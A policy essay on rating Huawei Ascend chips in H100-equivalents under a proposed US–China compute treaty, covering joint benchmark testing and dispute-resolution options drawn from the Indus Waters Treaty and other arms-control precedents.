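Ascend chips have separate units for multiplying matrices and for simpler operations. *CANN Bench* (2026), a paper with a Huawei contact address, says a programmer has to control how data moves through the memory, how the matrices are divided and when each unit works. When Huawei's engineers moved DeepSeek's code directly to the Ascend 910C, it ran into several bottlenecks. Starting many small operations wasted time, so the engineers merged these into larger ones. The chip also had to keep converting stored data into the layout that suits its matrix units, so they stored the data in that layout from the start. An engineer who had worked only on Nvidia chips might not have known to make either change.

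Testing with common software would hide much of this work. Triton is a language for writing code that can run on several makers' chips, but *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) found Triton's Ascend version far slower than Huawei's own library. There is also no standard correction for poor tuning. When *AscendGYM* (2026) tested attempts to optimise code on the 910C, some tasks became much faster and many hardly improved.

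Suppose a 910C runs at 0.9 of an H100's speed when each chip uses its maker's best software, but at 0.5 when both use common software. Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, a party could hold 1.11 million 910Cs if the chips were rated on their makers' software, or 2 million if they were rated on common software. China might therefore argue that common software is fairer, while the United States might insist on Huawei's best software.

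Washington would have the better argument, because China's large developers will use Huawei's best code. But the people who know best how to make an Ascend run fast would want it rated low, and the Americans would have less experience with the chip.

To deal with this, a joint test could accept the fastest valid result from either side's engineers and refuse any result slower than one the maker had already published for the same task. Huawei then couldn't submit code that produced 1,200 tokens a second under the conditions in which it had reported 1,943. Common software would still help check that both sides were timing the work in the same way.

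### A proposed joint chip test

No treaty contains a test like this. The following is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

Each side would host a test of its own chips, with the other side's engineers present. Unlike the exhibition proposed earlier, this wouldn't require either government to hand over its newest chips. Each site would also run identical software on a few Nvidia H200s to check that the two teams' procedures gave the same result.

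The visitors would choose which chips to test by picking serial numbers at random from those already delivered to data centres, since a host that chose the samples could pick slow ones. For a chip model nobody had installed yet, they would pick from the first production batch.

**The number of chips.** This depends on how much individual chips vary. To estimate the average speed to within e percent, with 95% confidence, the testers need about

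n = (1.96 × s ÷ e)²

chips, where s is the standard deviation between chips in percent. If s is 3, they need 9 chips for a margin of 2% and 35 for a margin of 1%. If s is 5, they need about 25 and 97. They could test a few dozen first to find out what s is.

Large models need a different kind of test because they run on many chips at once. Huawei's decode result, for example, came from 160 chips working together. Such a system is a single sample however many chips it contains, and its slowest chips may limit its speed if the others have to wait for them. The visitors would therefore repeat the test on at least one other system.

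Engineers could choose the number format, provided the model's answers met an agreed accuracy target, as in the MLPerf benchmark. The 910C has no FP8 circuits, and Huawei used an 8-bit integer format instead. Requiring FP8 would exclude the chip, and requiring FP16 would make it look much slower than it is in use.

The parties would have to fix the test conditions in advance, because they affect the measured speed. When Huawei's engineers gave the 910C shorter prompts, its decode speed rose from 1,943 to 2,733 tokens a second. It fell to 538 when they required a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50. Each run should last several hours, because a hot chip may slow down. Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) mentions a report that Huawei's chips regularly overheated.

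To protect its secrets, the host would keep control of its chips and code. The visitors would supply the prompts on the day, time the answers, check their accuracy and record the power each machine used. They wouldn't see the source code or the detailed traces that show what each part of a chip is doing. The 1990 protocol similarly let the host fit devices to keep the measuring cables from picking up unrelated signals from the weapon.

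Power readings would also help to catch a host that was limiting its chips' performance. If a chip drew far less power than usual during heavy arithmetic, the host would need to explain why. But a host could make the chip waste power, so a normal reading wouldn't prove that the chip was running at full performance.

The visiting American engineers could begin with a simple test, FP16 matrix multiplication. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 910C at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen reached about 324 TFLOP/s on each of its two dies in this test, or 85.5% of peak. If the engineers got a similar result, the two sides could stop arguing about the chip's arithmetic and concentrate on its software. But operations limited by memory reached only 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOP/s on the same hardware, so the matrix multiplication test couldn't supply a rating.

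### When both sides accept the measurements

The parties could agree on every result in a joint test and still disagree about a chip's rating, because a chip has a different speed on every task. The two governments estimating nuclear yields did not have this problem, because each explosion has only one yield.

An example from outside AI shows how widely the performance ratio between two chips can vary across tests, even if nobody is cheating. *AscendFHE* (2026) compared an H100 with an older Ascend chip, the 910B3, on a form of encryption that lets computers work on data without decrypting it. The H100's peak speed in 8-bit matrix arithmetic is 2.56 times the Ascend's, but it finished the main task 7.85 times as fast. On individual operations, it was 5.67 to 10.79 times as fast. *AscendFHE* attributes much of the Ascend's delay to moving data between its two kinds of processing unit, and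 better code may reduce that delay.

Joint testing would still narrow the dispute. If engineers from both countries agreed that a 910C ran at 0.7 times the speed of an H100 in training and 1.1 times in decode, neither government could credibly ask for a rating of 0.5 or 1.5. To choose a number between 0.7 and 1.1, the governments would have to decide how much each kind of work should count, and more measurements wouldn't help with that.

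## Who decides when the parties still disagree?

If two governments accept the same test results but still want different ratings, someone has to choose a rating, or the treaty has to work without an agreed one. Recent work on verification mostly does not address this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an AI agreement needs an institution to resolve disputes as well as rules and technical ways to check compliance, but they analyse only the technical measures in eight earlier proposals.

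In an invented case with realistic figures, Huawei ships a chip that does 791 TFLOP/s in FP16 and eight times that in its own 4-bit format. (Nvidia's Rubin has an FP4-to-FP16 ratio of 8.75.) Joint tests find the format accurate enough for inference but not for training. The chip is 0.8 times as fast as an H100 in training and 1.6 times as fast in inference.

Suppose China rates a new chip at 0.8 H100-equivalents because the treaty is meant to limit training, while the United States insists on 1.6 because it expects most of the chips to run trained models. If China has a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents and its other chips use up 600,000, it could install 500,000 of the new chips at its own rating but only 250,000 at the American one.

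### Consensus between two governments

In the simplest arrangement, a rating takes effect only when both governments accept it, as in the Standing Consultative Commission. Either can block a rating without giving reasons.

Until the parties agree on a rating, the treaty's default rule determines what they may install and strongly influences who has to make concessions. If the declared rating applies in the meantime, China can install all 500,000 chips and has no reason to negotiate, whereas a ban on installing unrated chips would leave the United States with no reason to negotiate. Having no default may be worse than either, because China would install 500,000 chips and report a total of exactly 1 million units, while the United States would count 1.4 million and accuse China of exceeding its cap by 40%. A provisional rating from a formula would at least give both countries the same number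 to use.

A dissatisfied government could take the matter to its leaders or offer a trade. Washington might accept a low rating for the Huawei chip if Beijing accepted a low one for an Nvidia chip. This would preserve the balance between them but loosen both caps. If each rating were 30% too low and each party filled its cap with the underrated chips, each would have 43% more computing power than its cap was meant to allow.

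The best argument for consensus is that neither government has to let outsiders decide how much of a strategic technology it may own. Both governments will also have accepted any rating that takes effect, so neither can easily disown it later. But these advantages don't help if the governments never agree on a rating.

### A technical body that either side can veto

Scher and colleagues propose a Coalition Technical Body under a director-general, with an Executive Council above it. The council's first members would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

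The draft is inconsistent about how the body changes a definition. Article III says the body "proposes" changes, while Article XIV says it "may change" definitions, subject to the veto. If the council does nothing, a proposal would probably lapse, but a change would stand until somebody vetoed it. Allowing changes to stand by default could save time with chips nobody cares much about, but it wouldn't help with the Huawei chip, because China would veto a rating of 1.6 and the United States would veto 0.8.

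Until they agreed, the draft's ambiguous definition of an H100-equivalent would apply. The new chip counts as 0.8 by FP16 speed and as 1.6 by TPP in its 4-bit format. Each government could therefore say it was applying the treaty.

The director-general can make some changes immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. These changes can affect the limits on training runs, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research, but not chip ratings. They last 30 days and then need the council's approval.

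The director-general could still respond to the dispute indirectly, by cutting the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. Under the limit of 16, and leaving aside the draft's memory limit, a site could have 20 undeclared Huawei chips at China's rating of 0.8, but only 10 at a rating of 1.6. A limit of 8 would bring in every site with 11 or more of the chips, even at China's rating, but also every site with 9 to 16 H100s, including American sites. After 30 days China could refuse its approval, and the limit would go back to 16.

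In this case the lapse favours China, which only has to wait a month. More generally, it favours whichever government wants looser limits, because changes that respond to a security risk will nearly always tighten them. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. It does protect the written limits, but new chips and better algorithms can weaken a limit without any change to the text, and the same veto then blocks the change needed to restore it.

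The director-general also depends on both governments. The council appoints the director-general for four years and can renew the term once, so a director-general who ruled against China in the first term would probably not get a second.

### The draft's dispute procedure

Under Article XI of the draft, a party that raises a concern should get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is based, allows 10 days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the party, it can ask the Executive Council for help. The council can have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

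If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the council needs consensus, and nothing in Article XI stops a member from taking part in its own case, so a finding against China would need China's agreement. The procedure could work against a country outside the council, but in a dispute between the United States and China it only sets a deadline for replying.

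The remaining options are drastic. A party can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must then hand over or disable all its covered clusters, which neither government would do over one chip. Article XII also allows a party to act against activities aimed at developing superintelligence, including by sabotage and military strikes on hardware. Under the draft, these measures are a last resort, and the council reviews them.

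A disputed rating alone wouldn't justify such action. But an undeclared site with 15 of the Huawei chips would be legal if each chip were rated at 0.8 H100-equivalents, for a total of 12, and illegal if each were rated at 1.6, for a total of 24. A government that already suspected a secret project could treat the site as evidence. The drafters would need a way to settle ratings before a disagreement reached that point.

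### A binding expert on the Indus

The 1960 treaty that divides the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan lets one expert make decisions that bind both governments. The two countries negotiated it for nine years with the World Bank's help. Pakistan has most of the rights to the three western rivers, but India may build hydroelectric plants on them if the designs stay within certain limits. The two governments therefore often disagree about technical details that seriously affect Pakistan's water.

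*The Indus Waters Treaty* has three stages for settling a disagreement:

1. A *question* goes to a commission of two, normally senior engineers, with one from each country.
2. If they can't agree, it becomes a *difference*. Either commissioner can send it to a neutral expert if he thinks it is on the treaty's list of technical matters.
3. If it isn't on the list, or the expert thinks it should go further, it becomes a *dispute*. The governments negotiate, and either can demand a court of arbitration if the talks seem likely to fail or the other side delays them for more than a month.

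According to ASIL Insights (2025), the court has seven members. The World Bank appoints the expert and helps set up the court but doesn't judge the case. The expert's decision is binding, and neither government has a veto.

India and Pakistan first used a neutral expert in their dispute over India's Baglihar dam on the Chenab river. They disagreed about several of the dam's features, including its *pondage*, the water a plant can store to vary its output. India calculated that the plant needed 37.5 million cubic metres, and Pakistan said the correct figure was 6.22 million, according to the Embassy of India's *Baglihar Dam cleared by neutral expert*.

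Pakistan asked for an expert in January 2005, and in May the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. He held five rounds of talks with India and Pakistan and visited the site with them. On 12 February 2007 he set the pondage at 32.56 million cubic metres, as Water Power Magazine reported. This was 13% below India's figure and more than five times Pakistan's, so he did not simply pick the midpoint.

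Both governments presented the decision as a success. Pakistan's water minister said the expert had found the design in violation of the treaty and urged India to respect the binding verdict, according to Business Recorder's *Baglihar dam design violates treaty* (2007). An apparent American diplomatic cable carried by Dawn reported that the Indian press had celebrated a victory. India said the changes to its design all came from calculations and didn't affect the treaty's basic principles. A rating of, say, 1.2 for the Huawei chip might likewise let both Washington and Beijing claim victory.

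The decision came 25 months after Pakistan's request. If a dispute over a chip took that long, Huawei could, on its current schedule, already be selling the chip after next. A panel could work much faster if the parties appointed its members in advance and the joint tests had already supplied the data.

Lafitte also decided the pondage of one dam but didn't settle the general rule. In 2013 Pakistan told India that it didn't consider his interpretation of the treaty valid. A court was still ruling on pondage limits in May 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). If a chip panel's decisions didn't apply to similar chips, the parties could have the same argument about each new number format.

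### Two forums for one disagreement

The next major disagreement concerned two other Indian plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. To settle it, in 2016 Pakistan asked the World Bank to help set up a court of arbitration, and India asked the Bank to appoint a neutral expert. According to the World Bank (2018), the treaty doesn't give the Bank the power to choose between the two procedures.

The treaty bars arbitration of a difference while an expert is dealing with it, but this didn't help in 2016 because no expert had started work. Past cases probably also influenced each government's choice of forum. The expert in the Baglihar case had mostly sided with India, and in 2013 Pakistan had used an earlier court's ruling to argue against India's designs.

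In December 2016 the Bank paused both procedures so that the governments could find a solution. They hadn't found one by March 2022, when the Bank resumed the process. That October it appointed both an expert, Michel Lino, and a chairman for the court. India had opened the Kishenganga plant in 2018, during the pause. The delay favoured India because it was the side that was building. A delay in a compute treaty dispute would likewise favour China if it could keep installing chips under its own rating of them.

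India refused to appear before the court and maintained that the Bank had breached the treaty by setting it up. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights*.

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed terrorists backed by Pakistan, which denied any role. India then announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up support for cross-border terrorism. The treaty has no provision for abeyance and stays in force until the two governments ratify another treaty that ends it.

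On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty was still in force. Khaleej Times' *India rejects tribunal decision on India-Pakistan water sharing treaty* (2026) reports that the court also ordered India not to build the Ratle dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the expert's decision, which is due by July 2027. India replied that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" over its sovereign decisions, according to The Tribune's *‘Illegal body’: India rejects Hague court’s Indus Waters Treaty ruling*. If the expert meets that deadline, his decision will come about eleven years after the original requests.

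The Indus treaty is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument about giving experts binding authority. Its procedure settled a difficult technical question between two hostile governments, and both accepted the result at the time. The procedure broke down when they disagreed about who had the authority to decide, and India suspended the treaty over a security crisis unrelated to dam design. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise lead a government to suspend a compute treaty and its expert panel on chips.

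### A panel for the Huawei chip

Under a compute treaty, the provisional rating could apply while a panel of engineers heard the case, and neither government could block the panel's ruling. If the panel chose a rating of 1.2, China could install about 333,000 chips.

Supporters of a panel could point to its speed and consistency. The same panelists would judge Nvidia and Huawei chips and publish their reasons. If Washington persuaded them to give full weight to an unusual number format on a Huawei chip, they would presumably do the same for Nvidia's NVFP4. Each government would therefore have to consider how its arguments would affect its own country's next chip.

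But by choosing 1.2, the panel would also decide how much inference should matter. A government might let engineers measure a chip but not decide how many chips its army and companies could have. If China lost, it could comply, or it could say that the panel had exceeded its authority and keep counting the chip as 0.8, which would be similar to India's response.

The parties would also have trouble finding neutral experts. Dams use mature technology, so a Swiss engineer could understand both sides' calculations. Few engineers know Huawei's chips well without having worked for Huawei or its customers, and many engineers outside that group have built their careers on Nvidia's hardware.

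### A majority vote

In MIRI's earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), a 15-member council would decide. It would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The council would try to reach consensus on changes to definitions, but after 24 hours a majority of those present and voting could decide. No member would have a veto, and because the quorum is ten, six votes could be enough.

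Suppose the technical staff proposed 1.6 and all 15 members voted. If Britain and France joined the United States, the United States would still need five of the ten elected members. Most of these would probably own few of the disputed chips, and their votes might depend on trade, aid or promises of accelerator sales. If the proposal failed, the chip would remain unrated and the old definition would stay in force until the staff proposed another number and the council voted again.

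If China lost the vote, it could comply, ignore the rating or give notice of withdrawal. The council could find China in violation by majority vote, though enforcing that finding would be harder. Under the later draft, the council couldn't make such a finding without China's agreement.

Voting is fast, and one government can't hold up a change that everyone else wants. This could be valuable in a treaty with many members. The Montreal Protocol protects minorities better by requiring majorities of both developing and developed countries. In a treaty with two parties, a majority vote is the same as consensus. With 15 voters, the United States and China would both have to accept that a coalition could cut the number of chips they may hold.

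Scher and colleagues at MIRI evidently came to doubt that the 15-member council would work, and replaced it with one made up of the United States and China. They explain that power over the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and that the agreement is easier to modify if fewer parties have to consent.

### Experts for facts, governments for weights

The arrangements can also be combined. One option is to let experts decide what the chip can do and governments decide how much each kind of work should count. If w is the weight on inference, a geometric mean gives the Huawei chip this rating:

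rating = 0.8^(1 − w) × 1.6^w = 0.8 × 2^w

| Weight on inference | Rating | Chips China could add |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 500,000 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 420,000 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 354,000 |
| 75% | 1.35 | 297,000 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 250,000 |

The governments would do better to fix the weight, w, in advance for all chips, along with the accuracy that a number format has to reach. If they chose w after seeing the test results, they would have their original argument again, this time about w. With both values fixed, the experts' findings would determine each chip's rating without a vote. At a weight of 50%, the Huawei chip would get 1.13.

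Governments would still try to choose weights that favored their own chips, and they would know roughly what was coming, since Nvidia and Huawei publish their plans years ahead. But the same weights would apply to chips that neither company had designed yet, so governments would be less certain who would gain. A panel could then stick to questions that engineers can test, such as whether the 4-bit format reaches the required accuracy. This would give a government that lost a ruling less reason to say that outsiders were making its security policy.

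### Making the panel pick an offer

Another option is *final-offer arbitration*, in which each side submits a number and the panel must choose one of them. This is meant to discourage exaggeration. If the panel instead averaged the two numbers, China could lower the result from 1.2 to 1.0 by declaring 0.4 rather than 0.8.

Suppose instead that the panel privately thinks 1.1 is right and has to pick the closer offer. China's offer of 0.8 is off by 0.3 and the American offer of 1.6 is off by 0.5, so China wins. The United States would have won with an offer of 1.3. Each government therefore has a reason to make a more moderate offer than its opponent.

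How moderate depends on how well they can predict the panel. Suppose both think that the panel's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4, and that each cares only about the average result. If China offers 1.0, the United States can expect these averages:

| American offer | Chance that the panel picks it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.20 |
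| 1.5 | 38% | 1.19 |
| 1.6 | 25% | 1.15 |
| 1.8 or more | none | 1.00 |

The best offer is 1.4, and by the same calculation China's best reply is 1.0. The gap between the offers is as wide as the range of estimates the governments consider possible. If joint tests and fixed weights narrowed that range to between 1.1 and 1.3, the gap would narrow with it. Final-offer arbitration therefore works best when the experts have already settled most of the facts.

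Its disadvantage is that one side loses completely. Under this rule the Baglihar expert would have had to choose India's 37.5 million cubic metres, because his own figure was much closer to that than to Pakistan's 6.22 million. Pakistan might have made a more moderate offer if it had known the rule, but if it still lost, it couldn't have claimed any success. This method seems more suitable for small differences between ratings than for disputes over a new format that could double a rating.

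### When the other side won't disclose

A panel can't do much if the maker's government refuses to supply chips or explain the format. The London Naval Treaty of 1936 used an escalator clause instead. The United States, Britain and France agreed to limit the size of their warships, but Japan had left the negotiations, so the clause let members exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did.

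In 1938 the three governments asked Japan for assurances that it wasn't building battleships above the treaty's limit. Japan refused, and they raised the limit for themselves without having to prove how big the Japanese ships were. They had guessed right that Japan was exceeding the limit but underestimated by how much. The *Yamato*, which Japan was building in secret, was much larger than even the new limit allowed.

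Suppose China installed 500,000 of the disputed chips and refused to let anyone test them. China would count them as 400,000 units, and the United States would count them as 800,000. An escalator clause could let the United States raise its own cap by the 400,000-unit difference, to 1.4 million units. This response is milder than leaving the treaty, and it would reduce what China gains from secrecy.

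The United States might also be overestimating the rating. If a later test and a 50% weight on inference put it at 1.13, the chips would have been worth only about 166,000 units more than China had declared, less than half of the extra allowance. The clause should therefore apply only when a government withholds samples, not whenever it disputes a rating. The extra allowance should end once tests produce a rating, although chips already installed under it would be hard to take back.

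An escalator clause suits a treaty meant mainly to maintain a balance between the two countries. It makes less sense in a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, because if China might have too much computing power, the clause would let the United States have more as well.
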